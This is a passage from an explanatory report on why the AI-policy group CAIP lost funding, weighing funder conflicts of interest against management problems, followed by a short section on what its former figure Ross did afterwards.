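Another commenter pointed out that many large funders have investments in AI companies or close ties to people who do, which could bias them against groups that try to slow AI development. The commenter was not confident that this had hurt CAIP, and noted as a counterexample that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, had helped fund CAIP. Funders did not mention press coverage or investments among the reasons they gave Green-Lowe, although a donor influenced by either might not have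 said so.

Of these explanations, the one about CAIP's own management is the best supported, mainly because it came from a sympathetic insider who had at first believed something else. It would be much stronger if even one funder had confirmed it publicly.

### Ross after CAIP

Ross has kept his own ventures going. He recorded his 2026 podcast interview about Negronis at a Brigadoon gathering, and Brigadoon's website still advertised Caracal that January. There is no known book by Ross on globalization, Caracal newsletter from 2026, or comment by him on AI since his resignation.
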